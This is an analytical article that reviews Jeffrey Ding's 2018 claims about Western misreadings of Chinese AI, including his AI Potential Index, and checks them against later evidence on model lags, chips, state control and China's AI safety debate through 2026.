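# Jeffrey Ding's 2018 Claims about Western Misreadings of Chinese AI, and How They Held Up

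## What did Ding say the West got wrong about Chinese AI?

Jeffrey Ding is an American scholar of international relations who studies China's technology policy, especially on artificial intelligence (AI). He became widely known as a graduate student for *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), his report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued in the report that four common beliefs about Chinese AI were myths, and estimated China's AI capabilities at about half of America's. He also ran ChinAI, a weekly newsletter in which he translated Chinese writing on AI into English.

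The report came out in March 2018. In October 2019, at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference, Ding gave an interview to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. He also gave a talk there titled "Re-deciphering China's AI Dream", which drew on more than seventy issues of the newsletter. Wiblin and Harris (2020) released the interview on 6 February 2020 as *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, with about twenty minutes of the talk appended. The episode therefore reflects Ding's views a year and a half after the report.

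### The alarm of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "New Generation AI Development Plan" (the State Council plan). In Ding's translation, China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a "world-leading" level in some AI fields by 2025, and become the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each stage had a sales target for the core AI industry, including more than 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) by 2020 and more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. A market research firm had put the industry at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so meeting the 2020 target would require tenfold growth in three years.

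Chinese officials had their own reason for urgency after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's British laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Two professors who advised on the State Council plan called the defeat a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 frightened the United States into spending on science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* says China learned from AlphaGo "that they were behind the West".

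Americans soon spoke of a Sputnik moment of their own. In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of a Pentagon advisory board, told an audience at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that China would catch up by 2020 and be "better than us" by 2025. He added that "by 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI" (CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017). He recalled Sputnik, said "This is that moment", and called for a national strategy. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, told Clark (2017), in *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now*, that Schmidt was "absolutely right" and that the speech had reminded him of Nikita Khrushchev threatening to bury the West.

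Schmidt made the State Council's goals sound stronger than they were. The 2025 goal covered only some fields of AI, and leading the world in innovation is a looser aim than dominating an industry. He was also less alarmed than his most striking lines made him sound. When a questioner pressed him, he said he expected the American lead to last about five more years, and that China might have caught up by then.

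### Four myths

Ding built the report in four parts and hung one myth on each.

| Part of the report | Belief Ding disputed | His correction in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | China's AI planning began with the State Council plan | Ministries, cities and companies were already at work; the plan made an existing priority official |
| Components | China's approach is top-down and monolithic | The central government guides, but agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments pursue their own interests |
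| Capabilities | China is winning the AI arms race | China scored 17 and America 33 on his AI Potential Index, a rough estimate of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities |
| Consequences | China hardly discusses AI ethics and safety | Substantive discussion was emerging, though without consensus |

The myth about when China's AI planning began influences the other misreadings. People who think the State Council plan had no precursors tend to see it as a sudden bid for supremacy rather than as one more in a long series of documents, many of which achieved little.

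Ding listed those documents as evidence. In 2016 the State Council issued a five-year plan for strategic and emerging industries that ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks, behind tasks such as rural broadband and better television networks. Four central agencies published an "Internet Plus" and AI plan for 2016 to 2018, with the goal of an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. An April 2016 robotics plan set a target of 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. In February 2017 the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to a list of fifteen research "megaprojects", which receive substantial funding. In June 2017, a month before the national plan, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry.

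Ding saw AI as the latest of several technologies that China had promoted this way. A 2006 science and technology plan had launched sixteen earlier megaprojects and made home-grown innovation an explicit goal. Biotechnology had gone through similar stages from the 1980s, beginning with a modest programme, followed by a coordinating centre and then a national policy with substantial funding.

Specialists had made much the same point within weeks of the plan's release. In August 2017, Laskai noted in *Beijing's AI Strategy* that ministries, provinces and cities such as Shanghai and Tianjin already had AI policies. He argued that Beijing needed another because the Ministry of Science and Technology wanted to regain control of the field. The same month, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, called the plan a legacy of central planning and compared it to a letter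 to Santa Claus. Ding cited Laskai's article and credited the work of others in general terms. Since most specialists in Chinese policy had not made the mistake, "the West" in Ding's argument has to mean executives, officials and headline writers.

The documents are enough to refute the myth as Ding stated it, but they give weaker support to two things he said later. In the 2019 interview he spoke of a "long trajectory", but the plans on his list that mention AI by name all date from 2016 or 2017. Only Chinese technology planning in general goes back decades. He also told Wiblin that the central government was in a sense following the lead of companies and local governments. The evidence for this is good in the case of companies. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) described the state as riding a wave of private development. When the science ministry named Baidu,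 Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek to a "national team" in November 2017, it assigned them projects they had already begun.

The evidence for cities is more mixed. The Shanghai and Wuhan policies that New America lists date from November 2017, four months after the national plan, and most city plans echoed its themes. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* reprints a news report that mentions the Tianjin fund and describes local governments as following the central government's cues. Tianjin acted before July 2017, but by then Beijing had been signalling its interest in AI for more than a year. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), Ding said that he had probably overemphasised government policy and would now look more closely at localities and at firms such as iFlytek.

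### Who was chasing whom

Many Western observers thought that China had taken the lead in national AI strategy and that their own governments had to catch up. Ding told Wiblin and Harris that Chinese writers thought China was the one catching up. The Obama White House had issued three reports on AI in 2016, and Japan, which the Chinese saw as a "robot superpower", had its own plans.

The report describes a 2017 book in which researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government think tank surveyed rival strategies under headings such as "'Defend the lead' America". They called the United States "undoubtedly the forerunner" in AI research and said that China had followed it and Canada in releasing a national strategy. Searches for AI on Baidu, China's main search engine, jumped in October 2016, when the first White House report appeared, though the year's biggest spike came after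 AlphaGo's victory. Some analysts saw similarities between the American reports and the State Council plan. Creemers and colleagues noted that the plan's drafters admitted that China had produced no major original results in AI and lagged in the chips that machine learning needs.

Ding took all this as a sign that American policy might partly shape China's. He cautioned in a footnote that an American who sees Chinese officials reacting to America may be assuming that they think like Americans.

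### Why the misreadings arose

Ding's explanation was partly about funding. Agencies and interest groups in both Beijing and Washington gain by saying their country is falling behind, because alarm brings in money, and this helps explain how each side could believe the other was ahead. Ding thought anxiety also played a part. AI is so abstract that people mix it up with worries about disinformation, jobs and the meaning of intelligence, and governments respond by writing a plan, as if having one solved the problem. He said most academic work on the subject finds that central planning for complicated and uncertain technologies is often flawed and can even do harm. If he is right, an ambitious plan is poor evidence of a country's ability in AI.

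Ding (2019) also wrote, in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, that Chinese outlets translate and analyse important English-language news about AI within a day or two, while little Chinese writing on AI reaches English readers. As an example of what those readers missed, he cited an essay by the investment writer Li Guofei, published at a time of headlines about Chinese technology giants outspending Silicon Valley. Li interviewed insiders at Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, and reported that the company's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as their "private property", and that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. The essay bears directly on the belief that Chinese firms had an overwhelming advantage in data, and few Western commentators could have read it. However, one essay cannot establish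 the state of Chinese AI, and Ding chose which essays to translate. He also did not think Chinese sources were sufficient by themselves, since foreign correspondents get stories that censored media cannot carry.

In the London talk he described two further habits of thought, which he called the technology abstraction problem and the China abstraction problem.

The technology abstraction problem is the use of "AI" as if it were one thing that a country could have more or less of. Ding's example was a US Department of Commerce proposal for export controls on fourteen categories of technology, including AI. The AI category ranged from branches of mathematics to specific kinds of hardware, and it overlapped with the separate categories for robotics and advanced surveillance. To avoid the problem, Ding divided AI by depth and width. Depth is the layer of the industry: the basic software that programmers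 build on, the algorithms that firms license to one another, or finished products such as smart speakers. By one count he cited, about two-thirds of the basic software came from American companies. Width is the field of use. Saying that China leads in language processing means little without naming the language, since Chinese firms have every reason to be better at Chinese.

The China abstraction problem is the habit of treating the country as a single actor. Ding's example was a vote on the coding method for 5G mobile networks, part of setting the technical standards that let products from different makers work together. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, voted for the position of the American chip company Qualcomm, whose rival in the contest was China's Huawei. When the vote leaked, it set off a public argument in China, and Lenovo apologised while denying that it had voted against Huawei.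 Ding told the story to show that Chinese companies make alliances across borders when it suits them. Though he did not dwell on it, the story also shows that national loyalty put pressure on Lenovo even though it had not decided the vote, because the managers felt they had to answer to the nation for a commercial choice.

A related assumption is that each technology belongs to one country. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, its largest outside the company's headquarters, had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, and over 500 of them were working at large Chinese technology companies by the time of Ding's 2019 article. The laboratory was also essential to Microsoft, so it would be arbitrary to credit its work to either country alone.

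Ding included his own work in this criticism. He showed the London audience his AI Potential Index as an example of technology abstraction, and admitted that the title "China's AI dream" was meant to get people to read the report. In his later writing he tried to use the word "AI" sparingly and to name the ministry, city or company he meant.

### Description and forecast

Ding told the Future of Life Institute that the report was "very much just a descriptive paper", and most of it was. His claim about the origins of Chinese AI planning is only about the past, so events after July 2017 can't affect whether it is true. His claims about central control and the safety debate describe China in 2017 and 2018. They could be accurate for those years and still mislead a reader who relied on them in 2023. The index is also a snapshot, assembled from figures for various years up to 2017. Ding wrote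 in the report that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the long-term course of Chinese AI.

Even so, he made some predictions. He wrote that catching up in AI hardware might take China a long time, "if it happens at all", and that AI might be the first technology in which China set the world's standards. His boldest prediction, for which he gave no date, came in testimony to a US congressional commission in June 2019. Two months later, he summed up that testimony by saying that China was "not poised to overtake the US in the technology domain of AI".

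## Was China's AI capability half of America's, and what happened to the gap?

Ding estimated that China had about half of America's AI capability by averaging a handful of statistics. He identified four drivers of progress in AI: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. He chose one or more statistics to stand in for each driver and worked out each country's share of the world total. He averaged the shares within each driver, then averaged the four results with equal weight. A score of 100 on the resulting AI Potential Index would mean that one country had complete control of AI.

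| Driver | Proxy measure | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Financing for makers of FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile users, 2016 | 20% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
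| Commercial sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| Commercial sector | Equity funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

China's four driver scores (5.8, 20, 16.8 and 25.9) average 17.1, and America's (46.2, 5.5, 37.3 and 41.1) average 32.5. Ding rounded the averages to 17 and 33. Before rounding, China's average was 53% of America's.

These figures all measure inputs to AI development, not what AI systems could do. The index has no separate measure for graphics processors (GPUs), although Ding wrote that they were the best chips for training AI, and that four of America's ten leading chipmakers specialised in them while none of China's did. Half of the hardware score comes from the money raised by makers of FPGAs, a less important kind of chip, and that figure covers only two companies in each country.

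### How firm was "half"?

Ding's report includes alternatives to some of the figures he used. One Chinese study gave China 33% of the world's AI investment and America 51%, making China's share five times as large as in the source he chose. China also had 31.8% of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2017, close to America's 33.6%. Ding left supercomputers out of the index because he thought other chips mattered more at the time. Including these figures, or removing the data driver, changes the result considerably.

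| Version of the index | China | US | China as a share of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.1 | 32.5 | 53% |
| Without the data driver | 16.2 | 41.5 | 39% |
| With the other estimate of AI investment | 19.3 | 33.2 | 58% |
| With supercomputers as a third hardware measure | 19.3 | 31.5 | 61% |

Some components of the score were also unstable. China's share of start-up funding rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. With the 2016 figure, China's overall score would have been 14.

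China trails America in every version of the index, so the index was good evidence against the belief that China was winning. A separate comparison by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used six categories and also put America first and China second. The evidence that China had half of America's capability is much weaker. That figure depended on which statistics Ding could find for both countries and on his decision to weight the drivers equally, though he reported that experts disagreed widely about which drivers mattered most.

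Ding tested one objection to equal weights. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of Baidu, argued that data was the decisive ingredient and that China's lead in it would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere. Ding calculated that data would have to matter "over four times" as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to draw level. The correct figure is about 5.2, which makes his argument against Lu slightly stronger. If *w* is the weight of data relative to each other driver, the scores are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6. Ding had multiplied the data score by a factor *x*, divided the other scores by *x*, and found that *x* was 2.29. The relative weight is therefore 2.29 squared, but he noted only that both steps involved a factor of more than two.

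### Ding's retreat from the index

Ding told Wiblin and Harris that colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI had debated whether to release the index. By October 2019 he agreed with the doubters, telling his London audience that the result was "not a good approximation". He said he had meant it as a first attempt to show overall what a country could do if it devoted all its resources to advanced AI.

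The proxy for data bothered Ding most. He used the number of mobile users because he had found projections of China's share of the world's data but none of America's. The American figure, 416.7 million, is larger than the country's population, which suggests that it counts subscriptions rather than people. In the interview he said the number of mobile users made no meaningful difference to which country would get a head start in self-driving cars. Data was the only driver in which China led, so the weakest proxy in the index was also the most favourable to China.

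Ding offered a replacement for the index in his June 2019 testimony, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He compared the two countries' scientific inputs and outputs, then went through AI by layer and by field, a division he used again in London. He found that the United States kept structural advantages. The method gives no single number, but it lets a reader see where a country is ahead and check the claim.

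Ding also thought that people overstated the value of China's data. Part of the mistake, he told Wiblin, was confusing an advantage in surveillance with an economic one. Plentiful data can help an authoritarian government watch and control its population, but better facial recognition does not necessarily make a country much richer. He expected the larger economic gains to come from manufacturing, transport and logistics. His 2018 report had already given reasons for caution. China's barriers to moving data across its borders kept foreign companies out, but they could also cut Chinese companies off if other countries pooled their data. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, had suggested to him that future systems might need less ready-made data because they could train in simulations.

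This view has held up well, though partly for a reason Ding did not give. Large language models came to dominate the field, and they learn mainly from huge amounts of text, much of it collected from the web. A company can get that text without having hundreds of millions of domestic phone customers.

### "Years, not months"

Ding returned to the comparison in June 2023, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Toner and Jenny Xiao. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned the US Senate that regulation might slow American companies and let China move ahead. The three replied that China trailed in language models by "years, not months", so fear of China was a poor reason to avoid regulation.

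They based their estimate of the gap on interviews with Chinese researchers, who said the country's models were at least two or three years behind. They also argued that publicity had made Chinese models look better than they were. WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from a Beijing institute, had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only recorded examples when it launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot.

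Their other reasons concerned the conditions Chinese companies worked under. Chinese laboratories relied heavily on adapting foreign research, so the authors compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who slows down when the leaders do. The laboratories also relied on American chips. Of the Chinese models the authors studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones. Censorship was a further burden. One chief executive joked that a Chinese model could not count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

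Five months later, L-Squared and Zhang checked the claim in *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk. They gave three Chinese chatbots and OpenAI's GPT-4 ten prompts covering five kinds of office work, such as summarising and editing. Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, came close to GPT-4 at brainstorming, summarising, writing in Chinese and finding information online, though GPT-4 edited English better. The other two were less impressive. Baidu's ERNIE, for example, summarised an interview about Kenya as a comparison of North and South Tasmania. L-Squared and Zhang thought Kimi's results cast doubt on a years-long gap, but they called their own method "far from rigorous" and expected harder tests to favour GPT-4.

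Whether "years" was right depends on how one measures the lag. One measure is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. In July 2023, a model from the start-up MiniMax placed above GPT-3.5, which had powered the first version of ChatGPT eight months earlier, in a crowdsourced Chinese ranking. L-Squared and Zhang had doubts about the organisation behind that ranking, so this is only weak evidence that the gap was already a matter of months. Another measure is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched GPT-4's more capable successor, GPT-4o, in December 2024, so China needed at most 21 months to match GPT-4. By that measure, "years" was a forgivable exaggeration, but the Chinese researchers' estimate of two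 or three years was too long.

### From DeepSeek to December 2026

The claim was a poor guide to what came next. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that worked through problems at length before answering. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the best models available to the public. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first model of this kind, 130 days earlier. Nineteen months after Ding and his co-authors wrote that the lag was years long, it was about four months on this measure.

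Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the first closed model to have scored as high on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot, whose chatbot had stood out in the 2023 tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until the next release. The software developer Willison (2026) recorded that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, and counting from then the initial lag was 52 days.

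Other estimates of general ability are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index, which combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months, so there is little sign that the gap is closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

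The lag is longer in computer security. In October 2026, Barry reported for Epoch AI that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

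These studies compare open models with closed ones, but they are a useful indirect measure of the gap between China and America because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. The comparison leaves out Chinese models that their developers keep closed, which could make China look weaker than it is, and models that American companies have built but not released, which could make China look stronger.

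Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, so Chinese models were usually further behind than they were then.

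Whether China appears to have caught up also depends on which American model is used for comparison. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

### Why three months behind is not "half"

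China's three-month lag does not show that the index was too pessimistic in putting its capability at half of America's, because a lag and a share measure different things. Three months can be a small difference when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast. Test scores don't give a share of ability either. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 points are 92% of the 368 scored by Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model, but that does not make Kimi "92% as capable", because a score of zero does not mean zero ability.

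The quality of a country's best model is also a poor measure of how much AI the country can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. By that measure, China has had about a seventh of America's capacity. In 2026 China was therefore close to the United States in the quality of its best models but had far less than half as much computing power, so an average of the two measures would not describe either accurately.

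Another passage in Ding's 2018 report was a better guide to later events than the index. He wrote that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world but still lacked fundamental innovation. Quick replication would help explain how Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with much less computing power, since reproducing a method usually takes fewer resources than discovering it. It would also explain why they have followed closely without taking the lead. His 2019 judgement that China was not poised to overtake America still held in December 2026.

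### Chips and decoupling

Ding was most pessimistic about hardware, where he doubted that China would catch up soon or at all. His index scored China's hardware at an eighth of America's, close to the one-seventh ratio in Epoch's figures on computing power. The match is partly luck, because Ding's proxies covered chip production and chip company financing, while Epoch's figures cover where AI chips end up. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Still, his pessimism has held up, both as a description of 2018 and as a forecast.

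In the 2019 interview he explained why China had struggled for about forty years. The Cultural Revolution had removed a generation of scientists, who would have trained the next one. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and a company that leads in one generation of chips learns things that help it lead in the next. This favoured established manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC.

But he also saw a way for China to narrow the gap. The industry names each generation of chips by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips, and Ding suggested that "maybe seven nanometers is not that much better than 15". If the gains from each new generation were shrinking, being a few generations behind would be less of a disadvantage. By 2023 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was producing seven-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones. But TSMC had by then moved on to three nanometres,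 and the newer generations remained valuable for AI, because developers train models on many thousands of chips at once and small savings in power and space add up.

American policy makes his suggestion hard to test fairly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips, and it tightened the rules a year later. Chinese chipmakers have since lacked some of the best machines, so their continued lag does not show how far they would have got with those machines. The restrictions also bear on a question Ding left open in 2019, whether a country with enough money could simply buy as much computing power as it wanted. After 2022 a Chinese company could no longer legally import the best American chips at any price, though in mid-2023 it could still rent them from American cloud companies.

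Ding had called computing power "a very salient lever of influence", so he saw that such a policy could matter. Yet he was sceptical of "decoupling", the idea that the American and Chinese technology industries were separating. He said that nobody had a good way to measure it, and that people would point to one area of AI where ties were weakening and conclude that the whole system had split. His objection was sound, and later events partly support it. Trade in advanced chips broke down because the US government decided that it should, but Chinese companies kept publishing models that anyone in America could download. Still, a reader who took his scepticism as a forecast would have been badly prepared for October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of those chips, which were harder for Chinese AI companies to replace than anything else they got from America.

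## Was he right about central control, the safety debate and social credit?

### Who controls Chinese AI?

Ding began his case against the second myth, that China's approach to AI is "top-down and monolithic", by citing fights between Chinese ministries over technology policy. When officials drafted the 2006 science and technology plan, scientists resented the bureaucrats' control over research so much that a group of them attacked the draft in the journal *Nature*. Ding saw signs of a similar fight over AI. The "Internet Plus" plan had made four agencies responsible for the field, but the State Council plan put its implementation office under one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and left out the other three. When the office opened four months later, it included 15 government bodies. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own three-year plan.

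This is good evidence that the Chinese state is not monolithic, but weaker evidence against top-down control, because 15 offices can compete to carry out the same order. Ding made a stronger argument when he told Wiblin and Harris that most of China's leading AI research happened in private laboratories, at Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

His report also described the state's means of control. More than 35 technology companies had set up Communist Party committees, which check that a company follows the party's objectives. Regulators were discussing taking 1% stakes in the largest companies, which would give officials board seats and the right to monitor content. Local governments and state-owned companies had put more than $1 billion into start-ups through "guidance funds", though none of the 911 funds had yet sold an investment successfully. The science ministry had picked its "national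 team" of four companies.

The state soon used its power over these companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba, a member of the national team, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. That July they ordered app stores to remove the app of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York. A state-backed fund also took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with a board seat, much as Ding had described.

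The crackdown is compatible with Ding's account of 2018, because companies did pursue their own interests and regulators moved against them partly for that reason. But anyone who expected the state to limit itself to an "important guiding role", in Ding's words, would have been surprised by how quickly it could overrule the country's richest companies.

In a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, titled *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said that the balance was still shifting both ways. A recent reform had given the science ministry more say over policy direction but had taken away its management of research grants, and the second change could give scientists more influence.

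He also discussed draft rules for generative AI the government had published that April. The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate and objective, which no developer of a large language model could do. Ding predicted that officials would soften the draft but keep making companies responsible for politically sensitive content. He was right on both counts. The final rules, issued a month after his prediction, asked companies to take effective measures to improve their data and exempted models not offered to the public. Companies must still pass a security assessment and register any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. He was less accurate in predicting that this burden would push companies away from consumer chatbots and towards business software. By 2025 ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had more than 100 million monthly users.

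### Who paid for the leading models?

DeepSeek's history supports Ding's view that the state does not direct everything. The company grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research, and it was not on the national team. In October 2026 it raised a reported $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Tencent was on the national team, but it is a private company with its own reasons to invest in a leading laboratory.

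Other developers have relied more on public money. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments in the company now called Z.ai. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues for Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, concludes that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but does not fully explain it.

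Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the roles of the state and companies with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state plans power stations and data centres together, moves computing to western provinces where land and electricity are cheap, and guarantees demand for Chinese chips through its purchasing rules. Provinces and cities compete for talent, and companies compete within this system. Yu calls the result "managed pluralism". Like Ding, Yu describes competing interests, but puts more weight on the state's power to set the terms of competition.

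### Could Beijing stop open-weight releases?

Chinese companies' practice of giving away their best models became a test of central control in 2026. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. According to Quartz (2026), officials also considered restricting who could invest in Chinese AI companies. Two months earlier, a group of legal scholars had proposed sorting AI into tiers. Developers would only have to register ordinary open-source software, but would have to keep the most powerful systems inside China or withhold them from the public.

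On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that China bans or restricts for export. The draft would ban exports of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of AI agents built mainly for defence or core government work. A state-media account that Stan cites gave three thresholds for large models:

- more than 10²⁶ calculations in training
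- more than 2 trillion parameters
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), so a new model of that size would be over the limit.

The proposal left companies a good deal of freedom. It excluded technology that was already public and models that foreigners use through an app, a website or a connection to the developer's servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Companies had to start registering certain transfers at once, before the rules were final. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open-source release, according to the state-media account. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro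 less than three weeks after the proposal.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security. Webster reasons that officials must have thought the risks of earlier releases acceptable, since the government could have prevented them. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, likewise argues that the October proposal is a sign that Beijing could close off the supply but is not doing so now.

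Ding's description of 2018 was accurate, and part of it is still useful. Companies often move first, and the central government does not plan each breakthrough. But the government can stop companies, and since 2020 it has shown that it will. Ding's account explains this power less well than it explains who starts AI projects in China.

### Did China meet its targets?

The State Council plan set gross output targets for the core AI industry, which covers general technology such as chips and basic software, and for related industries that apply that technology, such as smart vehicles.

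| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 150 billion yuan | More than 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | More than 400 billion yuan | More than 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | More than 1 trillion yuan | More than 10 trillion yuan |

The core AI industry has, by official count, grown much faster than planned. The industry ministry put it at about 500 billion yuan in mid-2023, above the 2025 target. In January 2026 it estimated the 2025 total at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, which would exceed the 2030 target.

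These figures are hard to interpret because the AI industry has no settled definition. For 2020, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, put the whole industry at about 300 billion yuan, while the consultancy iResearch put its core at about 150 billion. CAICT's figure is twenty times the 2017 estimate that Ding used, yet CAICT reported growth of only about 15% in 2020, so it must have been counting far more companies or sales than the 2017 estimate did. Ding had warned in 2018 that the line between core and related industries was "fuzzy".

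Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence for central planning. Webster points out that the plan's drafters could not have known that a Google paper published shortly beforehand would lead to large language models. Meinhardt and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Chinese commentators asked why five years of planning had not produced such a breakthrough in China. The industry outgrew the plan's targets partly by following a line of research that the drafters had not foreseen.

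### Was there a safety debate?

The fourth myth Ding identified was that there was "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety in China. His report contained evidence both for and against that view.

Some figures suggested that Chinese researchers were hardly involved in the safety debate. More than 150 people attended the 2017 Asilomar conference in California, which produced a well-known set of principles for beneficial AI, but only Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute had funded 37 safety researchers, none at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

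On the other side, a chapter of the 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and CAICT discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. At a seminar to launch the book, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI rather than worry about it too much, while another legal scholar wanted to address its problems in advance. In the 2019 interview, Ding also cited Zhou Zhihua, who runs a leading AI laboratory at Nanjing University. Zhou had argued in the China Computer Federation's journal that researchers should not touch "strong AI", roughly meaning a machine with human-like general intelligence.

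The figures show that Chinese researchers rarely took part in Western safety institutions, but a researcher could worry about AI without attending a conference in California. The writings are evidence of a Chinese discussion, though they come from too few authors to show how common their concerns were. The book also had a strategic motive, as it presented leadership in AI ethics as a way for China to seize "the strategic high ground". Ding had enough evidence to refute the claim of "no discussion", but whether there was "little" remained open. He was careful about this himself, telling Wiblin that the Chinese debate was less mature than the Western one and that censorship ruled out some subjects, including the use of facial recognition against ethnic minorities.

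He was still cautious in 2023. He and his colleagues had looked at about 20 Chinese language models and found that about half of the accompanying papers had a section on ethics, governance or safety. Most of these sections dealt with bias and offensive content. Ding told *Asterisk* that discussion of long-term dangers was "not as robust and deep" as in the West.

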